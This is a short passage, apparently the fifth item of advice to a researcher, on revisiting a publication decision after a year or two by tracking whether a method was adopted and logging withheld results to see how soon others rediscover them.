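5. **Set a date to check it.** After a year or two, she can find out whether companies adopted the method, whether alignment researchers used it and whether it worked on newer models. She should also keep a dated list of results she withheld and note when somebody else publishes them. Withheld results are one of the few sources of direct evidence on how long rediscovery takes.
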